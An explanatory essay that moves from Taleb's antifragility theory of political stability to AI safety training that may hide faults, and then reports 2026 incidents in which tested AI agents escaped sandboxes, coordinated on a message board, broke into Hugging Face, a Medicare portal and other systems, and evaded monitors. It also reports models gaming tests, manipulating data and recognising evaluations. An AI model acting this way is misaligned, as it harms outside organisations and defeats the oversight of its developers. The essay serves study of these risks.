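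The body is a different case again. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) applies the same mathematics to medical doses, where a small amount of a stressor can help and a large amount can harm. Someone who stops exercising loses strength, but the missed exercise does not accumulate and harm him later. He can regain the strength by exercising, without first suffering an injury.

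Political anger has no obvious unit of measurement, and no one knows how fast it fades. It may grow under repression, but it may also fade, or the people who feel it may emigrate. Taleb's argument about politics depends on which of these usually happens.

### "The Black Swan of Cairo"

Early in 2011, uprisings drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth responded with an article in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Black Swan of Cairo". A black swan is Taleb's term for a rare event with huge consequences that observers did not foresee. Taleb and Blyth argued that when leaders suppress ordinary ups and downs, risks build up while the system looks calm, and that the longer the resulting crisis is delayed, the more harm it does. They saw the same pattern in the financial crisis of 2007–08.

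They supported this mainly with analogies, several of which appear in *Suppressing Volatility*, Farnam Street's notes on the article. One is the sandpile, a common image for hazard that builds up. In another, a man who has spent ten years in a sterile room takes a crowded subway train and soon dies because he has lost his resistance to germs. In Taleb's "turkey problem", a turkey trusts the farmer who feeds it until the day he kills it, because it infers safety from a quiet past. The turkey's calm life hides the danger but doesn't create it. The three analogies describe different mechanisms, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

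The article is more convincing about the role of triggers. Many commentators blamed the uprisings on rising commodity prices. Taleb and Blyth compared this to blaming a bridge's collapse on the last truck to cross it. Prices rose in many countries in 2010, but few of their governments fell.

The Arab uprisings fit the claim that delay makes the explosion worse only if we count how long each ruler or ruling family had held power. Civil war broke out in Libya, which Muammar Gaddafi had ruled for nearly 42 years, and in Syria, which the Assad family had ruled for 40, but not in Tunisia or Egypt, whose presidents had ruled for 23 and almost 30 years. The order reverses if we count regimes, because Tunisia's ruling party had been in power for about 55 years and Egypt's military-backed regime for about 59, both longer than Gaddafi or the Assads. A likelier explanation is that the Tunisian and Egyptian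 armies refused to fight for their presidents, while large parts of the Libyan and Syrian forces did fight.

In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran made a better argument that repression hides warnings when he explained why the East European revolutions of 1989 had surprised almost everyone. He said that people who dislike a regime hide their dislike until enough others are protesting. Suppose that one of ten citizens will protest alone, and that the other nine will join once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 people, respectively, are already protesting. One person protests and nobody follows. But if one of the two citizens who were waiting for two protesters becomes willing to join just one, she joins and others follow one at a time until nine people are protesting.

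In this example, one small change of mind could have started a revolution at any time, but neither the ruler nor the citizens could see this. The danger did not build up, and an honest opinion poll would have revealed it without any unrest.

Hiding information can also kill people without bringing down a government. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who feared punishment reported inflated harvests, and the state took grain that villages needed to survive. Tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959–61, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

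### "The Calm Before the Storm"

In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), Taleb and Gregory Treverton, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council, used the idea to assess countries. They looked for five signs of fragility: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political change, and no record of surviving past shocks. They argued that analysts can predict how badly a country will cope with a shock, even though nobody can predict which shock will hit it. They expected a $30 fall in the oil price to do Saudi Arabia far more than twice the harm of a $15 fall.

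Taleb and Treverton mainly contrasted Syria with Lebanon. Syria had looked stable under the Assads, but by the end of 2013 its civil war had killed more than 100,000 people. Lebanon had been through 15 years of civil war and the murder of a former prime minister, yet its rate of violent death in 2013 was lower than that of Washington, D.C. Taleb and Treverton credited Lebanon's decentralised government, its open economy and the sharing of power between its sects. They also thought that surviving turmoil protects a country from later turmoil, much as a vaccine protects against disease.

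Taleb had written in 2007 that Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy, so this wasn't simply hindsight. But the five signs do not explain Syria very well. Before the war its economy was quite diverse, with agriculture, industry and retail each providing between a fifth and a quarter of output, and its foreign debt was low. The regime had also crushed an uprising in Hama in 1982 and managed the succession from father to son in 2000. Critics thought that rule by a sectarian minority, drought and the war in neighbouring Iraq mattered more.

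Events since 2015 have not been kind to the essay's verdicts:

| Country | Verdict in 2015 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Robust so far | Banks froze deposits in 2019, and the currency lost about 98% of its value |
| Italy | No signs of fragility | Several changes of government, but no breakdown |
| Saudi Arabia | Clearly fragile | The monarchy survived a collapse in oil prices and a purge of princes in 2017 |
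| Egypt | Fragile | The military-backed government survived repeated currency crises |
| Venezuela | Fragile | The economy shrank by about three-quarters, but Nicolás Maduro kept power until US forces seized him in January 2026 |
| Russia | Between moderately fragile and fragile | The government survived sanctions, a long war in Ukraine and a mutiny in 2023 |
| Thailand | Robust, perhaps antifragile | The generals who had seized power in 2014 governed until 2019, and courts later removed two prime ministers |

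Lebanon is the most interesting failure. Taleb and Treverton called debt perhaps the most critical source of fragility, and Lebanon had one of the heaviest public debts in the world, so they would have worried about Lebanon if they had given debt its full weight. Its central bank had also held the exchange rate almost perfectly steady for more than 20 years, partly by borrowing dollars from the country's banks at high interest. This was a real case of suppressed volatility storing up a hazard. Losses grew on the banks' books while the currency looked safe, and Lebanon's political turmoil did nothing to reduce them.

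The score also depends on what counts as a large accident. Venezuela is a success for the method if the accident is economic collapse, but less so if it is the fall of the regime. Egypt's return to military rule after 2013 could mean that the country failed to recover or that its old order was very hard to break.

In 2017 the Saudi crown prince had dozens of princes and businessmen arrested. Authers (2017), in *Saudi Arabia crackdown and persistence of the unforeseen*, recalled that Taleb had called the kingdom the most fragile nation on earth. A more violent shock came in early 2026 from a war abroad, when Iran fired missiles at US bases in Saudi Arabia and several other countries (*Are we on the precipice of World War III?*, Responsible Statecraft, 2026). Allowing more protest or more changes of government at home would not have prevented those strikes.

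### Evidence from many countries

A single country's survival proves little about its stability, just as a few years without a blowout prove little about a drilling rig's safety. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an 80% chance of lasting 11 years, and one with twice that risk still has a 64% chance. The Saudi monarchy's survival since 2015 is therefore only slight evidence against Taleb, and its collapse would not have proved him right. North Korea's regime, which has lasted since 1948 despite a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, is also only one case.

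Studies of many countries are more useful, and they mostly count against the simple version of the thesis. "A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" (Goldstone et al., 2010) covers civil wars and other political crises between 1955 and 2003. Its model used regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities, and identified more than 80% of the crises two years ahead. Full democracies and full autocracies were both fairly stable. Partial democracies with bitter factional politics, which have plenty of visible turmoil, had by far the highest risk.

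Håvard Hegre and colleagues found in 2001 that partly democratic countries had more civil wars than either democracies or dictatorships, and that a recent change of regime raised the risk further. James Vreeland objected in 2008 that the usual measure of democracy partly reflects political violence, so it places some countries in the middle category because they are already fighting. When he removed those parts of the measure, the pattern largely disappeared. His correction weakens the evidence that partial democracy is dangerous, but it doesn't show that calm dictatorships are dangerous.

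Past shocks often seem to make countries more vulnerable. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that one coup makes another more likely, even after accounting for poverty. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*, 90% of the civil wars of the 2000s were in countries that had had one in the previous 30 years. Poverty and weak government may explain many of these repeats, but if earlier shocks protected countries well against later ones, the effect should be easier to see in the data.

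Taleb and Treverton can answer that they meant moderate change, such as power passing between Britain's Labour and Conservative parties, and shocks from which a country has recovered. Italy fits this description, with 14 prime ministerial terms in the 25 years before their essay. France's Fourth Republic and Weimar Germany fit less well. The Fourth Republic had more than 20 governments in 12 years before a military revolt in Algeria brought it down in 1958. Weimar Germany changed governments about as often, and by 1925 it had recovered from hyperinflation and an attempted coup by Adolf Hitler, but he came to power in 1933.

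Frequent elections can still make a country safer. Leaders learn from them that people are unhappy, and voters can remove leaders who don't respond. But the warning and the pressure come from the elections themselves, and a country can have both with little upheaval.

### Measuring fragility in advance

Critics of the 2015 essay complained that "fragile" and "moderately fragile" are too vague to act on, and that dozens of countries give some cause for worry. Taleb and Treverton had conceded that their signs could not show with confidence whether a country is stable.

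Taleb has defended the wider theory as mathematical. In a review of his book *Antifragile*, the science writer Michael Shermer had suggested that Taleb offer a checklist for preparing for black swans. In his reply to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, Taleb wrote that people can measure an item's fragility without its history or statistics, if they know whether harm to it accelerates. He added that Shermer had overlooked about 50 such rules in the book.

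Some systems can be tested for fragility before a shock occurs, and the test is simple. Taleb and Douady describe a government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the official forecast. Officials can tell from this calculation that the budget is fragile to unemployment.

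Nobody can do the same for a dictatorship, because no formula gives the harm from 10% more unrest. The test also measures only how harm grows with the size of a shock. A government could learn that a large uprising would be far worse than ten small ones and still not know whether preventing the small ones makes the large one more likely.

Researchers who try to measure antifragility directly have a similar problem. *RESMETRIC* (2025) presents a tool that scores a system by whether its resilience rises from one disruption to the next, so the system has to go through several disruptions before it can be scored. *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) concedes that antifragility "can be tricky to measure in practice" and suggests testing extreme scenarios in simulations.

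Specialists in risk analysis have been more welcoming. In *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, Aven (2015) concludes that the idea makes an important contribution to the field by drawing attention to how risk changes over time and to the need for some variation if performance is to improve. This claim is much weaker than the one about dictatorships. The political scientist David Runciman reviewed *Antifragile* harshly in the *Guardian*. In *Letter to the Editor of the Guardian Book Review Section*, Taleb accused him of barely skimming the book and of missing that its rules depend on convexity.

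Timing is a harder problem for Taleb. In the interview *Nassim*, he said of Saudi Arabia that he did not know what the trigger would be, but that "eventually something is going to collapse". Every regime ends eventually, so a prediction of collapse without a date can never be proved wrong. Taleb can fairly answer that prediction was never his aim. He told Knowledge at Wharton that because nobody can foresee black swans, people should make institutions better able to withstand them. Reducing debt and diversifying the economy is good advice on that basis, and a government can do both without allowing more unrest.

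### Who gains, and the risk of ruin

Taleb accepts that a whole can gain from shocks because some of its parts perish. Taleb and Douady give natural selection as an example of antifragility, since a harsher and more variable environment removes the weaker species, which gain nothing, and leaves the robust ones. A country may benefit when a bad cabinet loses office, and the ministers lose only their jobs. In a civil war, citizens die, and whether anyone may accept their deaths for the sake of the whole is a moral question rather than a mathematical one.

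Taleb also rules out any exposure to ruin. In Taleb and Douady's definition, a system is antifragile only if it gains from large favourable events and is also protected against large losses. They therefore say that measuring antifragility takes two numbers, one for each side. Taleb applies the same limit on losses to trial and error, which he would rather call "trial with small error". An inventor can recover from a hundred failed experiments if each does little damage, but not from one that burns down the laboratory.

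Small chances of ruin add up. A country that runs a 1% risk of destruction every year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and the lessons of smaller shocks are useless to it if it is destroyed. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb and his co-authors, argues that when an action might cause severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, its supporters should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. By that standard, nobody should tolerate a small accident for its benefits if it has a real chance of growing into one that the system cannot survive.

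## AI safety training that removes visible faults

Some AI researchers worry that safety training may remove the sign of a fault and leave its cause, because developers train a model until it stops producing the bad behaviour they have seen. Experiments support part of this worry. Narrow corrections can leave faults that reappear in other situations, but broader corrections have improved behaviour in tests not used in training.

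### How developers correct a model

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In training from human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For tasks such as coding, an automated grader may check whether the program works.

When testers find a fault, such as agreeing with a user's false claims, developers train the model on better answers or give the bad ones low scores. They may also add a filter that blocks certain requests or outputs, though this leaves the fault in the model. Then they test again. Training changes the model, but developers cannot easily read the change from its billions of internal numbers, so they mostly judge it by how the model behaves afterwards.

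OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded to failures that its existing tests had missed, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, and because several safeguards changed at once, training may explain only part of the improvement.

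A model that passes its tests usually gets more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: isolated research, use by employees, and use by the public, with a safety review before each move. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI also required a test of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developers intend, before wider use inside the company.

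### Symptom and cause

Suppose a coding model has learned to get high scores by any available means, and sometimes edits the tests that its program is supposed to pass. Its developers penalize these edits until the model stops making them. The model may now cheat less in general, or it may only have stopped editing test files. The developers see the same results either way, so they let it work on a company's live systems, where there are other ways to cheat and mistakes do more harm. If the edits had continued, the developers would have kept the model off those systems.

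Training away an AI model's visible faults combines a lost warning with compensating behaviour. People give the model more work, much as they build more houses behind a levee, so the danger can grow even if nothing builds up inside the model the way dead wood does in a forest. If training cuts serious mistakes from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and new permissions make each mistake three times as harmful, total harm rises once the model does more than about 3.3 times as many tasks as before. The extra work also has benefits, which may outweigh the added harm.

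*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) takes the worry furthest, arguing that safety training can make a model less safe. It also argues that training on a model's responses can teach only a "surface correlate" of safe action if the model has no information about what the user intends or has authorized. For example, whether a model should delete an account depends on whether the owner is asking. A model that sees only the request can learn which wordings look suspicious, but not who has the right to ask. This is a good argument for giving models information about intent and authorization. It is weaker for faults such as agreeing with false claims, where the model often has the information it needs.

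By 2023, before today's AI agents, critics were already saying that training from human feedback covers up problems. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the method at OpenAI, agreed that it can produce models that do nothing that looks bad but still do some bad things. He replied that researchers could still study models without this training or with deliberately weak supervision. That reply holds only if somebody keeps and studies such models. Christiano also doubted that leaving shallow problems visible would push anyone towards deeper solutions, because developers would try another quick fix.

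### Faults that reappear in other contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a known fault survives correction. A model trained on programs with security holes often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers deliberately gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this fault, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. When they asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, it gave almost no bad answers. When they also told it to format its answers like code, 0.41% were bad, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

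They also mixed faulty programs with good chat in a single round of training, and tried training on faulty programs that users had requested for teaching:

| Model and training | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers when the prompt resembled the faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, faulty code, then good chat | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% faulty code mixed with good chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
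| GPT-4.1, 20% faulty code mixed with good chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, faulty code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for poisonous fish dishes. After this training, GPT-4o gave harmless answers about how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when it was asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

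A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would probably have passed most of these models. By the rule of three, 800 harmless answers make a failure rate above about 0.4% unlikely, but only for ordinary questions.

The first row of the table is more encouraging than the others. Developers usually correct a model after finding a fault, and in this experiment doing so left only about ten bad answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They think such corrections may still be worth making, provided developers know that clean results on standard tests do not rule out a fault elsewhere.

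In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a less artificial case, a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour more in chats than in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes actions.

An agent's behaviour can also vary greatly between similar tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares two tasks in which models checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. When the report was for a journal submission, the models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs, often by manipulating the data, compared with 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. Anyone who tested only the grant task would have thought the models were nearly safe.

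Harmless changes to an agent can also affect its safety. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on 151 runs in which agents committed no detected safety violation. When researchers repeated the tasks with a harmless "skill", an add-on meant to help with the work, 50 of the runs contained a detected violation. Some of these might have changed by chance, but on one benchmark the overall measure of unsafe behaviour rose for all five models.

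### Fixes that carried over to new tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the best evidence that training can do more than hide a fault. They had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and cheating. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

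Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to make narrow fixes useless. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another therefore scored zero, while one that closed 40% on both scored 40%. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

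They then tested the methods on a benchmark kept secret from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. Because they also used this benchmark to choose methods for further study, they ran automated audits that had played no part in the choice. In these audits, another model talks to the trained one and tries to provoke the fault. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every audit, and the improvement also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large.

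When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalize. The same search can therefore produce a real or a superficial improvement, depending on how many ways the developers measure the fault. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. They reported none of these methods as successful.

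All ten faults already had good tests, and the agents would have had no target for a new or very rare fault. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through a lot of later training on other tasks. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a finding by Plaut that safety training in agents survived later training to make them more helpful, which is encouraging but comes from a different set-up.

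Much alignment research has no clear scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers could make systematic errors in work that is hard to check, and that neither people nor other agents would notice them. Developers would then fail to align the next model while feeling sure they had succeeded.

### Test awareness

Every test relies on the model behaving as it would in real use. Test awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training against covert behaviour had reduced it, but that the models had also become more aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

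Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes one test in five. Testers will measure a rate of 8%. Training then halves the real rate to 5%, but the model now recognizes four tests in five, so the measured rate falls to 1%. The developers see an eightfold improvement when the real improvement is twofold. If they respond by giving the model eight times as much work, it will misbehave four times as many times in total as before.

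In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to go ahead. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds for blocking the models. Chen and colleagues applied a similar rule when their agents worked on larger models and rejected any method that raised test awareness.

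### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, the developers get a warning before any harm is done. This works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do. Penalizing a model for reasoning that the monitor flags can teach it to stop writing about a behaviour while still doing it.

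OpenAI's guidelines therefore say not to show automated graders a model's written reasoning during training. A grader given only the result will miss some cheating that the reasoning would have revealed. OpenAI relies on separate monitors to catch it, and recommends a system that can alert a person on call and pause the training run.

OpenAI has not always managed to follow its own rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI examined the effects and became less concerned about these cases, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But OpenAI still expects enough of this training to make reasoning harder to monitor, and it has kept the rule.

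Following the rule may not be enough to preserve the warning. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on capability limits, with the conditions for passing the first limit focused on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI has also published some of its readability tests so that other developers can track changes in their own models.

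### Competition and the use of safety gains

Even a complete repair can lead developers to take more risk. For example, training from human feedback makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models this kind of risk compensation. Companies in the model choose between safety and performance, and better performance makes a company more likely to beat its rivals. When a safety breakthrough reaches all of them, each can build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and any that doesn't may fall behind.

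Suppose that each unit of performance adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a disaster and that competition pushes companies to accept a risk of 10%, so they build systems with a performance of 10. Nobody can yet build a system with a performance above 14. A breakthrough that cuts the risk per unit by a quarter lets companies raise performance to about 13.3, and the risk stays at 10%. A breakthrough that halves the risk per unit would let them go to 20, but they can only reach 14, where the risk is 7%.

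Reckless companies that had been building at 14 from the start would see their risk fall from 14% to 7%. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* points out the odd result that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they have no room left to use the gain for performance. It adds that a breakthrough can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. But the model leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough also helps researchers build systems beyond the old limit.

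This is a theoretical result, and nobody seems to have measured how much extra risk AI companies take when their models become safer. There is some reason to expect them to compensate more than drivers do. A driver who speeds up may die in a crash, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that a long line of research links both competition and harm to outsiders with greater risk-taking.

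However, companies do not always put performance first. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after safety incidents, which somewhat weakened its competitive position, and it complained that it did not know whether its rivals applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would let careful companies keep developing models without falling behind careless ones. In the example, a rule capping performance at 10 would let the public keep the whole benefit of either breakthrough.

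### Telling a repair from a concealment

Training that repairs a fault changes what a model does in situations the training did not cover, while training that only conceals the fault changes little except the results of the tests that guided it. Developers can tell the two apart only with tests that they have kept out of the training and that the model cannot distinguish from real work. Once they start adjusting a model to do better on one of these tests, they need a new test.

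Developers are more likely to repair a fault if they find its cause. If a model cheats because a grader rewarded cheating, they can correct the grader and train again, instead of only penalizing the cheating they notice. OpenAI's guidelines recommend looking for such rewards during training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also say developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, and remove its influence. Otherwise, a fault could survive in a second model after developers corrected it in the first.

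GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026, will be a useful case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more often went ahead without permission. These visible faults were the warning that stopped the release. OpenAI hopes to give the same underlying model more reinforcement learning, much as Christiano would have predicted. If a later version scores better on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, the scores alone will not show whether the training removed the cause of the faults.

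Outside assessors may be able to find out more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let four organizations examine its models and training. Apollo Research will have access to training data and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they won't get the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

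## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what followed

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' computers. The harm was limited and the companies could study what had gone wrong, so the incidents are a test of whether small accidents lead people to correct a dangerous system. Both companies tightened their testing within weeks. But OpenAI had done little about several milder warnings, and governments mostly responded with investigations and voluntary promises.

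### The break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated computer environments (sandboxes) without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained credentials and some private data. An internal research model did most of this.

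Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its review had missed.

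The Australian case came to light last, although it happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

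OpenAI did not correct its tests before July despite earlier warning signs, which suggests that visible failures do not reliably create pressure for repair. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service that hosted the board. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board.

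The managers who dealt with the crash did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. More small failures might not have helped, because the company already had the information, but it did not reach the people who could act on it.

OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signs should have prompted an earlier response. It also asked two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, so the review did not cover the decisions made in May and June.

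### Pauses and repairs

Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity evaluations has the clearest link to the incidents. The company stopped all of these evaluations on 23 July, the day its reviewers found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training. Testers now had to check the sandbox before each evaluation, state in the instructions what the model must not touch, and use a monitor that could detect violations and end the run.

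The cause of OpenAI's first pause is less clear. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to the escape of an unreleased model. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also separately cites early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. So OpenAI might have paused even without the attack on Hugging Face.

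The second pause was a response to an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents try to escape its sandboxes, and repaired flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

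The pauses were short, but OpenAI kept tighter controls when it resumed. It barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. Since August it has also required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack.

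Outsiders can check only some of these repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

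Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes further incidents at Anthropic reported that month, including attempts to get into government websites and a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. Reviews often find incidents months after they happen, so new reports do not by themselves mean that the repairs failed.

### Calls for a slower pace and the government response

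By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on how fast companies develop AI. Anthropic said the incidents had increased discussion of the subject. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer), and OpenAI promised to do the same.

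These commitments produced some outside access by December. OpenAI's agreement with four assessors gave them less access than the company had promised. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and interview employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's agreement responded directly to the break-ins, but an investigation of past incidents is narrower than permanent oversight.

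*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating both companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the incidents later became part of it. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to both companies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

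FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Such liability would give companies a financial reason to contain their tests even after public attention fades.

The White House asked for much less. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. No court can enforce it. Three days earlier Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The accord followed two months of publicity about rogue agents, but the timing alone does not show that the incidents caused it.

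Australia's government went further, setting up a taskforce on the Medicare case and ordering a rapid review by its agencies. By December it was planning AI safety legislation for 2027, and the incident had strengthened the case for it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Overall, the companies' new testing rules outlasted the pauses, but no binding limit on the pace of development had followed in the United States.

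### Months between accident and disclosure

An accident can only warn people who hear about it. In most of these cases, the owner of the system did not learn of the break-in until the AI company reported it:

| Break-in | When it happened | Developer found it | Owner learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on its own | 16 July |
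| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | By September | September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

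OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to Anthropic's. Anthropic began its review two days later and found break-ins that neither it nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running tests with an open internet connection.

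In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear about the break-in for nine days. The agency did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, so another intruder could have used it for almost three months.

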